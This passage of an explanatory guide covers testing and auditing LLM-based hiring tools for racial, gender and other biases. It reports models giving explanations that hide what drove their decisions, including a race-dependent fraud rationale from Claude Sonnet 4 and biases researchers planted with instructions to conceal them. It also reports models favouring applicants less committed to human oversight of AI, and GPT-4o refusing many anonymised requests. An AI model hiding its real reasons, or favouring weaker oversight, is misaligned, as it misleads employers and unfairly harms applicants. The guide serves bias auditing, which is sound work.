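The researchers tested whether the models valued languages in general by trying four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs for each combination of language and model. Spanish raised the share of applicants advanced by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and +2.0. Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This suggests the models were responding partly to the ethnicity that Spanish implies, but none of these results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The follow-up also left out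 QwQ-32B, the only model in which the original search had found the preference.

### Large effects that did not count

The search excluded some effects much larger than those in the table because the models had cited them. Applicants living in the employer's city did 20 points better than the same applicants living in a distant country. Stating a willingness to learn added 18 points, and international experience added 11.5. In all three cases, the model cited the attribute in every discordant pair. In a separate test, fluent English raised the share of applicants advanced by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its explanations.

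The researchers left these effects out because they were looking for influences that a reader of the explanations would miss. An employer has to consider both stated and unstated preferences. Some stated preferences are reasonable, but others may be unfair even though the model states them. For example, a penalty for living abroad could reflect an assumption about the applicant's nationality or right to work.

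The last column of the table includes many attributes that the search dropped before testing them, and some of these may have had little influence. The column is therefore not a count of significant effects, though the paper sometimes describes it as one.

A short list of unstated biases can make a model look fairer than it is. When the researchers ran the same search on university admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the applicant's race in 67.5% of its ordinary explanations, against 6.0% for GPT-4.1. The search therefore dropped race for Grok and reported a 2.6-point effect for GPT-4.1. Grok was more open about race, but the search did not measure whether it was fairer.

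### What the search can miss

The 30% threshold is arbitrary, but moving it would change little. Of 1,185 combinations of attribute and model in which some decisions changed, only 8.2% had a citation rate between 20% and 40%. In most of the others, the model cited the attribute in more than half of the pairs or in fewer than a tenth.

Deciding what counts as a citation is harder. The researchers used GPT-5-mini for this, and it agreed with two human readers on 84 of 100 explanations. Its mistakes were mostly counting a passing mention as a reason, so the search probably discarded some real unstated biases.

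The researchers also planted biases in a model that judged loan applications by telling it to favour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, all in the right direction. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini classified them as biases the model had cited.

The search lost the most attributes at the résumé-editing step, where the checking model rejected the edits for 167 of 257 proposed attributes. To make an applicant look older, the editing model added jobs from twenty years ago, which also added experience. To test the prestige of a school, it sometimes replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. Making a résumé longer also added achievements. The search therefore never tested these edits, including the ones for age, the attribute that showed the most consistent demographic change in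 Bone and colleagues' comparison of models before and after post-training.

Even the attributes that passed these checks could have effects too small to detect. With the corrected threshold and 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, the search could reliably find only gaps of about four or five points or more. When the researchers later measured nine attributes in Gemma 3 12B on all the résumés, the four that the search had flagged moved decisions by an average of 1.6 points, while the five it had not flagged, such as willingness to relocate and a professional email address, moved them by 2.0. An attribute's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

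The true effects of the listed attributes may be somewhat smaller than 3 to 5 points, because only attributes with large estimated effects are listed, and estimates selected this way are too high on average. The researchers nevertheless call their effect sizes lower bounds, because their cautious thresholds exclude borderline findings.

### Reading a model's explanations

A misleading explanation can seem sensible to someone who reads it alone. In one pair of loan applications, a janitor named Andre Thompson reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected him, calling the income "exceptionally high for a janitor" and citing suspected fraud. When it described him as African American, the model approved the loan and called the same figure a "strong income level".

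The pair proves little by itself, because the model's answers varied at random and it judged each version only once. But over 1,490 applications, the model approved the minority version 6 percentage points more often, and it cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the pairs in which its decision changed.

An employer can judge whether the preferences stated in a hiring model's explanations are fair, but can't tell from the explanations whether anything else affected the recommendation. Castleman and colleagues caught models inventing reasons for choosing between equally qualified applicants, but only because they had both résumés and knew that the qualifications matched. A recruiter reading about one real applicant has no matching résumé for comparison.

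Choosing a model trained to reason at length may not help. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with an ordinary model built on the same base. In the loan test, each model had three unstated biases and cited about 97% of the attributes that significantly affected its decisions.

A model may also describe a questionable preference in terms that sound like merit. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the opening paragraphs of 566 résumés to express different attitudes to AI. One version described practical use of AI without taking a side, and another stressed checking its output and keeping humans in charge. Seven models compared these two versions of each résumé in both orders.

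All seven models preferred the neutral version. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, that version's wins exceeded its losses by 72% of all comparisons, equivalent to winning 86% of them if there were no ties. The models often justified such choices by calling the less cautious applicant "efficient" or "strategic". The cautious applicant might well be better for a job that involves checking an AI system's work.

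Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. Gerszberg and colleagues found that it made their models less likely to recommend hiring. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of anonymised résumés, therefore used two prompts for each task, one asking for a short explanation before the verdict and the other for the verdict alone. An employer who plans to switch explanations on or off should test the tool both ways.

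### Models that prefer machine-written résumés

Some preferences concern how an application is written rather than the applicant. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common and removed the summary at the top of each. Nine models then wrote new summaries of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé. Each model was given only its own summary and the human one, in random order, and had to pick the stronger.

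| Model | New summary | New summary, adjusted | Polished summary, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 67.9 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

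*How much more often each model chose its own summary than the human one, in percentage points, from Xu and colleagues. The adjusted figures hold constant measures such as length, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé.*

These figures are gaps between two shares, so Pagan and colleagues misreport the paper's headline range of 67% to 82% as how often models chose their own text. An adjusted gap of 82 points means GPT-4o would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

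The first two columns probably overstate the bias. The models wrote their summaries from the whole résumé, so they could include qualifications that the applicant's own summary left out. In one published example, the applicant's summary mentions a "friendly and outgoing attitude", while GPT-4o's lists a degree, two languages and several past jobs. A judge who sees only the summaries has good reason to prefer the second. Adjusting for length and tone does not fully correct for this difference in content.

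The last column comes from a fairer test, in which the models polished the applicant's own summary and were told not to add or remove information. The gaps for the six larger models were still between 47 and 69 points. Polishing may improve the writing, which could explain part of these gaps. The researchers did not check the polished summaries against human judgment, but they did check the new ones. Nine people compared new summaries by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B with the originals, without knowing who had written which. All three models tended to choose their own summaries even in the pairs where people preferred the human version.

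### Its own writing, or any machine's?

A model that prefers its own text to a person's might prefer any machine-written text. Comparing one model's summaries with another's distinguishes these explanations, and the evidence for self-preference is much weaker in those comparisons.

After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own new summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points and over Llama's by 15.5. Llama showed no clear preference for its own, and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's over its own by 18 points. In the polishing test, all three judges, including GPT-4o, preferred the other models' versions to GPT-4o's. These results look more like a shared preference for certain writing than a preference for a model's own output. Most of the large gap in the table is therefore better described as a preference for machine-written text.

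Pagan and colleagues found smaller effects in the same direction when they tested newer models. When the judges saw only a cover letter, they scored letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured writer, 0.45 points above average on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the applicant's CV, the largest advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points. By comparison, well-suited candidates scored an average of 2.25 points above moderately suited ones on their CVs alone.

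With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash still rated its own letters 0.22 points too high, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference. The researchers traced most of the pattern to features such as readability and how closely a letter matched the job advertisement, and found little sign that the judges were responding to anything else that identified the writer.

### Effects on a shortlist

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, they entered five candidates twice each, once with a summary written by a human and once with a summary written by the model, and had the same model pick four of the ten entries. A model with no preference would pick two of each kind on average. The model picked the machine-written entries more often in every occupation, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting.

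The paper reports that machine-written entries were 23% to 60% more likely than human ones to make the shortlist. But the chart behind those numbers plots the difference between two percentages. If these are shares of the shortlist, as seems likely, a difference of 60 points means that machine-written entries took four times as many places as human ones (80% against 20%), and a difference of 23 points means they took 1.6 times as many.

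A real employer should expect a smaller effect, because the simulation showed the models only summaries and made them choose between equals. Pagan and colleagues included the CV and candidates of different quality. They found that in the worst pairing of writing models, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates fell behind weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. Candidates who used small free models on their own computers did worst. The effect is modest, but the people it harms can't know which model the employer uses.

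### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues first told the judges to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and consider only its content. The adjusted gap fell from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3.

They then had each judge vote with two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had little or no preference for their own writing. This reduced the gaps to between 23 and 30 points. However, the measured features of the writing explained almost none of the 1B model's choices, as would happen if it chose at random. Adding two random voters halves any preference, including a preference for better applicants. Before using this remedy, an employer should check that the panel still picks the better-qualified applicant in pairs where the right choice is already known.

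### Adding writing style to the test

A name swap can't detect a model's preference for certain writing, because both copies of the résumé contain the same text. A hiring tool could treat Emily and Lakisha identically in every pair and still favour whichever of them used a chatbot whose writing it prefers. If access to those chatbots differs between groups, their chances of being shortlisted will differ too, even if the name swap shows no bias.

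An automated search might also miss a preference based on which software wrote a résumé. A model that looks for attributes in a pile of résumés may not check for this one, and in Arcuschin and colleagues' search the same editing model wrote both versions.

The tester at the building-supplies company can check for it. She takes résumés that people wrote themselves and has the screening model and a different model each polish a copy without changing the facts. The tool then scores all three versions in full, each in a separate request. If both polished copies score higher than the original, the tool prefers polished writing, and the company has to decide whether a clerk needs to write well. If the screening model's own copies consistently score higher than the other model's, she should repeat the test with the models' roles swapped, so that the other model does the scoring. It is evidence of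 self-preference if each model gives its own copies the higher scores, whereas a higher score for the same model's copies both times suggests that both models like that model's style.

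## Testing under realistic conditions and after a repair

A simple bias test gives a model only a résumé, a job title and a short instruction. An employer's real prompt may also include the company's name, a page about its culture and a limit on the number of interviews. Adding these details can cause a model that treated applicants almost equally to treat them unequally, so a tool that passed the simple test may still be biased in use.

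### Adding an employer's details

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested for racial and gender bias using 120 real résumés from IT workers, though most tests left out nine very long ones. They made versions of each résumé with Black and white, male and female names and matching pronouns. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer an interview.

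Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences for favouring any group, including historically disadvantaged ones. A third asked the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth explained the principles of fair hiring over several paragraphs.

In the realistic version, the researchers added the company's name, a description of its culture from its public careers page, and usually the job's location. The table shows the results with Meta's details.

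| Model | Lean toward Black applicants, bare test | Same, with Meta's details | Advanced, bare test | Advanced, with Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
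| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

*Gaps in interview rates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions and calculated from the results that Karvonen and Marks published. A minus sign means a lean toward white applicants.*

The largest average gap was almost 12 points, and Mistral's gap reached 15 points with single instructions. Whenever the added details produced a clear bias, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused the bias, but the bias was about as large after they deleted that language. Details from Palantir, for a job in Texas, produced a bias in the same direction.

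Earlier studies with simple prompts reported that instructions against bias nearly eliminated it. These results show that such instructions aren't enough in a realistic prompt. We don't know how much the instructions helped, because the researchers didn't run the same prompts without them.

### Why the gap grew

The added details also made the models stricter, which left room for a larger gap. But if a model's assessments follow a bell curve, advancing 40% of applicants instead of 87% should only about double the gap. Mistral's gap grew sixfold, and Gemma 3 12B had no lean toward Black applicants before the details were added. The details seem to have changed how the models responded to names as well as how many applicants they accepted.

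The size of the gap was also hard to predict. With General Motors' details and an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, Mistral's lean was 5.7 points, half its lean with Meta's details. Gemma 2's was 5.3 points, more than twice its own lean with Meta's details. This is another reason to test with the employer's exact prompt.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer seemed to help at first. With Meta's details, Gemini's racial gap disappeared, but it returned at 7.4 points when the researchers added the top-10% limit. Karvonen and Marks call this the general pattern, but it doesn't fit GPT-4o, whose gap was 3.8 points with reasoning alone and 4.6 with both reasoning and the limit. This bias was also unstated, since the explanations never mentioned race or gender.

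Other wording can push a model the opposite way. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) changed the job postings and told six small models each candidate's race. Candidates who weren't white scored lower when the posting asked for "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style" than when it welcomed underrepresented groups. The models were rating how well the job suited the candidate, so some may have been predicting that the candidate would dislike the company.

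### Changing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from inside the model. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and recalculates them through many layers before it answers. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to particular ideas, including a person's race or gender.

To find the pattern for race, the researchers gave the model short invented scenarios about Black people and white people. They averaged the numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, and how far a text lies along it indicates which group the model associates with the text. (They also adjusted for how much each number normally varies.)

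The repair moves every text to the midpoint between the two groups:

new activity = old activity − (position − midpoint) × direction

Suppose texts about white people have an average position of 3 and texts about Black people an average of 1. The repair sets every applicant's position to 2, the midpoint, and leaves the rest of the model's activity unchanged. It does this for both race and gender, at every layer and every word, each time the model reads an application.

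The researchers applied the repair to the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Model | Lean toward Black applicants | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 34% → 33% | 46% → 33% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 48% → 67% | 59% → 67% | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 81% → 86% | 85% → 87% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
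| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 79% → 80% | 81% → 79% | 75.7% → 75.2% |

*Before and after the repair, with Meta's details in the hiring prompt. The hiring figures are averages over the four instructions, calculated from the results that Karvonen and Marks published.*

Across all tests, the gaps that remained after the repair were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. The repair also worked when membership in a college's alumni network was the only clue to race. Before the repair, Mistral and Gemma 3 12B favoured members from two historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. Afterwards, the gaps were 1 and 2 points in the opposite direction.

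However, these figures are averages over four instructions, and gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. With the legal reminder, Mistral went from favouring Black applicants by 14.4 points to favouring white ones by 3.2. With the instruction about hidden assumptions, Gemma 3 12B's lean toward women grew from 3.6 points to 5.4. Each figure comes from about 220 pairs, so chance could account for some of these changes. Still, an employer will use one instruction, and the average may not match the gap it produces.

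### What the repair costs and who can use it

On MMLU, a general knowledge test with multiple-choice questions on many subjects, three of the models lost about a point or less, but Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. A simpler repair, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The repair also changed how many people got interviews. Mistral reached equality almost entirely by advancing fewer Black applicants, while Gemma 3 12B advanced more of both groups. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to set a new cutoff.

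Neither measure shows whether the repaired models still choose the right people. A model could answer general knowledge questions as well as before but still be worse at noticing a missing qualification. The researchers didn't check this with applicants of known merit.

Most employers couldn't apply the repair themselves, because it requires reading and changing the model's internal activity. They use models such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini through the developer's service, which only accepts and returns text. They would have to switch to an open-weight model and run it themselves, or rely on the developer to make the repair. There also seems to be no published test of this repair on models released in 2026.

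### Telling the model to be fair, or removing the name

An employer who can't change the model can still change its input. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested two such repairs on five models, using 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. One was an instruction to ignore the applicant's name and gender. It reduced the advantage for women's names only from 0.162 to 0.137 points on a ten-point scale, a change small enough to be due to chance. The researchers tried one wording, so another might work better.

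An anti-bias instruction can also move a bias somewhere less visible. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four models on mortgage applications rather than job applications. Without an anti-bias instruction, the models gave "Other" as a reason significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 combinations of model, state and racial group. With a mild instruction, they did so in 35. Because "Other" is so vague, applicants from those neighbourhoods would have learned less about what to fix.

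Removing names worked much better in the Japanese study, where it eliminated almost the entire gap between men and women. This was expected, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name. The result confirms that the name caused the gap in this test, but a real résumé contains other clues to gender. Removing names also caused a new problem, because GPT-4o refused 42% of requests after the software replaced names with a placeholder for a private person.

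In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to résumés without names for 100 jobs in Singapore. The 18 models could identify the intended ethnicity and gender from these details almost every time. The models tended to rank résumés with Chinese and white male signals highest and those with Malay and Indian signals lowest.

When the models scored applicants one at a time, the male versions ranked above the female ones in all four ethnic groups. Tests with names have mostly found the opposite in recent models, so removing names could replace a bias toward women with one toward men. Some hobbies, such as building computers, may have looked relevant to the job, but the groups ranked in a similar order in occupations dominated by men and in those dominated by women.

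Applicants' languages revealed ethnicity most clearly, so an employer might remove those too. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave every applicant the same language and varied only the descriptions of community work and interests. Nine open-weight models still identified the intended background 76% of the time. With the faintest clues, success ranged from 9% to 69% across models. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that German résumés written by language models still revealed gender after the researchers anonymised them and made the wording gender-neutral.

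Recognising a group doesn't necessarily lead to bias against it. In Chen and Xiao's test, any common effect of background on the score was less than 0.13 points out of 100. Removing more text would also remove evidence of merit, since volunteer work may show leadership or a useful skill.

### Changing how the model gives its verdict

An employer can also score applicants one at a time, allow ties, or average the results from both orders of presentation. These repairs address problems with how the question is asked, but they can leave the model's preference intact.

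Tan and colleagues had models compare résumés in pairs, allowed ties, and averaged the results over both orders. The average difference between the best and worst groups' win rates was still 6.5 percentage points. When the models scored applicants one at a time, the groups differed by 6.3 points in how often they reached the top score for a job. Chance alone would produce some difference, but the models broadly agreed on which groups did well.

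Single scores created another problem. All the applicants for a job were equally qualified, so every group should have received the top score for every job, but on average a group did so for only about 30% of jobs. An employer who interviewed only the top scorers would reject many applicants over differences of a point or two.

Allowing ties had a stronger effect in Chen and Xiao's study. With a forced choice, one comparison produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. They call the ratio spurious, and the models did strongly prefer whichever applicant came first. But the ties may have hidden a small preference for one group.

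None of these studies compared all the repairs on the same models and résumés, so they don't show which works best. For closed models, removing names is better supported than adding an instruction, as long as the tester also checks what the remaining text reveals.

### When a summary passes the bias on

A hiring tool may use one model to summarise applications and another to score the summaries. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between these steps in *Bias in the Tails*. They had four models write nearly a million summaries of invented résumés, changing only the applicant's name. The names fell into eight groups, covering men and women from four racial groups.

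Each summary had three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth explaining how the applicant suited the job. The facts stayed mostly the same when the name changed. The last sentence usually did too, but in a small share of cases it changed a lot, especially in the three open-weight models. For a chief executive's job, Llama's summary mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name. Under a Black man's name it mentioned "staff management", which describes something he had done rather than something he could do.

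The researchers then had two models score each applicant's fit from 1 to 10, and counted how often the same résumé under two different names got scores on opposite sides of a cutoff of 6. If four of a résumé's eight versions pass, for example, 16 of the 28 possible pairs are split.

| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the last sentence of the summary | 8.8% | 10.2% |
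| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

*Share of name pairs with different outcomes, from Nghiem and colleagues. Gemma wrote the summaries.*

Outcomes were much less stable with only the last sentence of the summary. Using the whole summary mostly restored stability, and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more consistent with the summary than with the résumé. The exceptions were applicants whose last sentence had changed most in how active it made them sound. For these applicants, the whole summary led to a difference of at least two points between names in 15.2% of cases, about twice the rate for the résumé.

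Some groups consistently scored higher than others when the scoring models read the résumés. This difference almost disappeared when the models read only the last sentence, but individual outcomes depended more on the name. The callback gap between groups would not show this dependence on names, because the changes helped and hurt each group about equally. An applicant may still lose an interview because of a name, even without a preference for any group.

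Much of the instability had little to do with names. When the researchers ran the same application twice under the same name, 72% to 88% of the cases that had changed sharply with a different name also changed sharply between the two runs. An employer can therefore find most of the fragile cases by running each application twice, without knowing anyone's race or gender, and send those with large disagreements to a person.

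This experiment used scoring models in place of human recruiters, but people may also pass on a model's bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that favoured some races. The participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

### Retesting after a repair

Suppose the building-supplies company finds that its tool favours white names and adds a repair. The tester should run the whole tool again, with the company's own text, summaries and cutoff, in four steps:

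1. **Repeat the same pairs.** She reruns all of them, including those where both applicants got the same answer. If she reran only the pairs that had gone against Black applicants, the gap would probably shrink even without a repair, because some of those results were chance.
2. **Write new pairs.** She uses new names, résumés and postings, in case the repair works only on the examples that revealed the problem. She also runs the unrepaired tool on them, since the new pairs might simply produce a smaller gap.
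3. **Repeat the merit test.** The tool should still pick the better-qualified applicant and decline to choose between equals. A tool that rejected everyone would have no callback gap.
4. **Look for a gap in the opposite direction.** She records which group each gap favours, separately for each kind of job and each output, such as scores and salary estimates.

Suppose that before the repair, only the white applicant advanced in 70 of 1,000 pairs and only the Black applicant in 30, a gap of 4 percentage points in favour of white applicants. After the repair, the counts are 35 and 65, a gap of 3 points in favour of Black applicants. This gap is statistically significant, since McNemar's statistic is 29² / 100, or 8.4, well above the 3.84 needed. A report that gave only the size of the gap would show an improvement, even though the repair has reversed the bias. The company should change the repair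 before using the tool.

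## Checking a hiring tool already in use

An employer that has used a tool for a while has records of who applied and what the tool recommended for each applicant. These records reflect the employer's own postings, settings and cutoffs, which a test with invented applicants can only imitate. But real applicants don't come in matched pairs, so if the tool advances one group more often, the records alone don't show why.

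### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of adverse impact, which means that a hiring practice disadvantages a group enough to deserve investigation. A ratio below 0.8 does not by itself show that the employer has broken the law.

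Small groups often fall below 0.8 by chance. Suppose a tool advances half of all applicants and ignores race. With 50 Black and 50 white applicants, one group or the other would have a ratio below 0.8 about a quarter of the time. Investigators therefore also check whether the gap is statistically significant:

z = difference in selection rates / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate of the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each. If the tool treated both groups alike, z would be further from zero than 1.96 only about 5% of the time. (McNemar's test needs matched pairs, so it doesn't work here.)

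A tool can be biased even if its ratio is above 0.8. Kline, Rose and Walters' experiment assigned names at random, so the names caused the callback gap, but the ratio for applicants with Black names was still 0.92. Like the callback gap, the ratio is a weak check on a tool that advances nearly everyone. If a tool advances 96% of white applicants and 80% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.83, although the tool rejects Black applicants five times as often.

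### Two jobs and one average

Suppose the building-supplies company used its tool for two jobs last year.

| Job | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Accounts | 120 of 300 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

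For each job, the tool advanced a larger share of white applicants than Black applicants, with a ratio of Black to white rates below 0.8 and a z of about 3.6. The gap disappears when the company pools the two jobs, because most of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the tool advanced a larger share of both races.

Pooling the jobs can also create a gap. If the tool had advanced 80% of everyone who applied to the warehouse and 40% of everyone who applied to accounts, the pooled rates would be 50% for white applicants and 70% for Black applicants. White applicants would have an impact ratio of 0.71, even though both groups advanced at the same rate within each job.

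The company should therefore calculate the ratio for each job, then look for an explanation. Suppose 180 of the 300 white applicants for the accounts job had experience with invoices, but only 20 of the 100 Black applicants did. If the tool advanced 60% of the experienced applicants and 10% of the others, whatever their race, it would produce the rates in the table. Experience would then explain the whole gap, and the company would have to ask whether the job requires it. If the two groups had equal experience, the company would have to look for another cause, such as names or proxies for race.

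### The pymetrics study

Bommasani and colleagues found the same problem with pooling in real data. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software screened about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them large.

The pymetrics tool assesses applicants through 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. It is not a language model and does not read résumés. For each role, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from other people in its database by how they play. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The researchers counted 0.5 or more as a recommendation and anything lower as a rejection, because employers with thousands of applicants are unlikely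 to consider those who score lower.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | Further applications that would have advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1,519 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 647 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% | 14.7% | 29,320 |
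| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% | 25.9% | 11,513 |

*Results from Bommasani and colleagues. The pooled ratios follow from the published rates. The last column assumes that, in the positions with adverse impact, the tool had recommended the group as often as the most-selected one.*

No group fell below 0.8 in the pooled data, but when the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883. The shortfall is larger for Asian applicants because many more of them applied. Adverse impact against Black applicants was more common in computing and mathematical jobs (17% of positions) than in sales (3%).

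These counts include a correction for testing so many positions. Without it, the researchers would have flagged 136 positions for Black applicants and 75 for Asian applicants.

The estimate of about 29,000 further Asian applications is uncertain. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people stated theirs, so they expect the true total to be higher. But they also compared each group with whichever group did best for that position, and the best group's rate is partly luck, which pushes the estimate up.

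The study also can't show that the gaps were unjustified. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would do the job or of whether the games predict it. They also applied a US standard to applicants from around the world, and London was the most common city in the data.

The rates are weak evidence about language models, which read different material and make different mistakes. But the lesson about pooling applies to any tool that screens for several jobs.

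### The vendor's own audits

Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny, but they had analyzed all positions together. The company says it tries to remove bias from every model it builds. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that its owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment on the new study.

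An outside auditor had also passed the tool. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) used applications from 2022, pooled across many jobs, and reported impact ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants. The auditor said it was not certifying the tool as free of bias.

The audit's rates by race probably contain an error. If they and the audit's rates for men and women of each race were all correct, the tool would have recommended almost nobody who stated a race but not a gender. The audit may have counted those applicants in the total but left them out of the count of recommended applicants. Excluding them from both changes the ratios to about 0.94 for Black applicants and 0.89 for Asian applicants, which would still pass.

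Sarah Bana, a researcher on the pymetrics study, said in an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that buyers tend to accept an audit's finding without question. An employer should ask the vendor for results on its own jobs, because a pooled figure may mostly describe other companies' applicants.

### Rejection by several employers

In the pymetrics records, 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of about 42%, only about 3% would have been rejected by all four. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, which is only about 21 people.

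Some of the overlap arises because the tool reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days and different employers sometimes share a model. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. They estimated that a person would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

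Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with Kline, Rose and Walters' experiment, where different companies rejected the same applicants about as often as chance would predict. That experiment's applicants were fictional and designed to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because employers had little reason to agree about them. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who judged them separately would still often reject the same people. The pymetrics study shows that rejections overlap, but not how much of the overlap the vendor causes.

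### When people review the recommendations

Employers often have a person make the final decision, partly as a safeguard against a biased tool. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two white men and two men from one other racial group were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded the decisions of anyone who chose him. In every remaining decision, the participant had therefore chosen two men from one group and one from the other.

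Each participant did this four times, first without help and then with three sets of recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. One set was balanced, one was moderately biased and one recommended candidates of only one race. To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers based it on how often three real language models ranked white candidates at the top. After exclusions, 1,526 decisions remained.

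| Recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly candidates of the other race | 25% | 23% |
| Only candidates of the other race | 9% | 14% |

*Estimated chance that a participant chose more white candidates than others, from Wilson and colleagues.*

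With moderate bias, participants chose white candidates about as often as the recommendations did. They resisted the extreme bias slightly, but still followed it most of the time. (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who cite this experiment, connect its 90% figure with moderate bias, but it comes from the extreme version.)

The tool's recommendations could influence even people who called them poor. When the tool recommended only non-white candidates, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-paid jobs. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations chose candidates who went against racial stereotypes up to 13 percentage points more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

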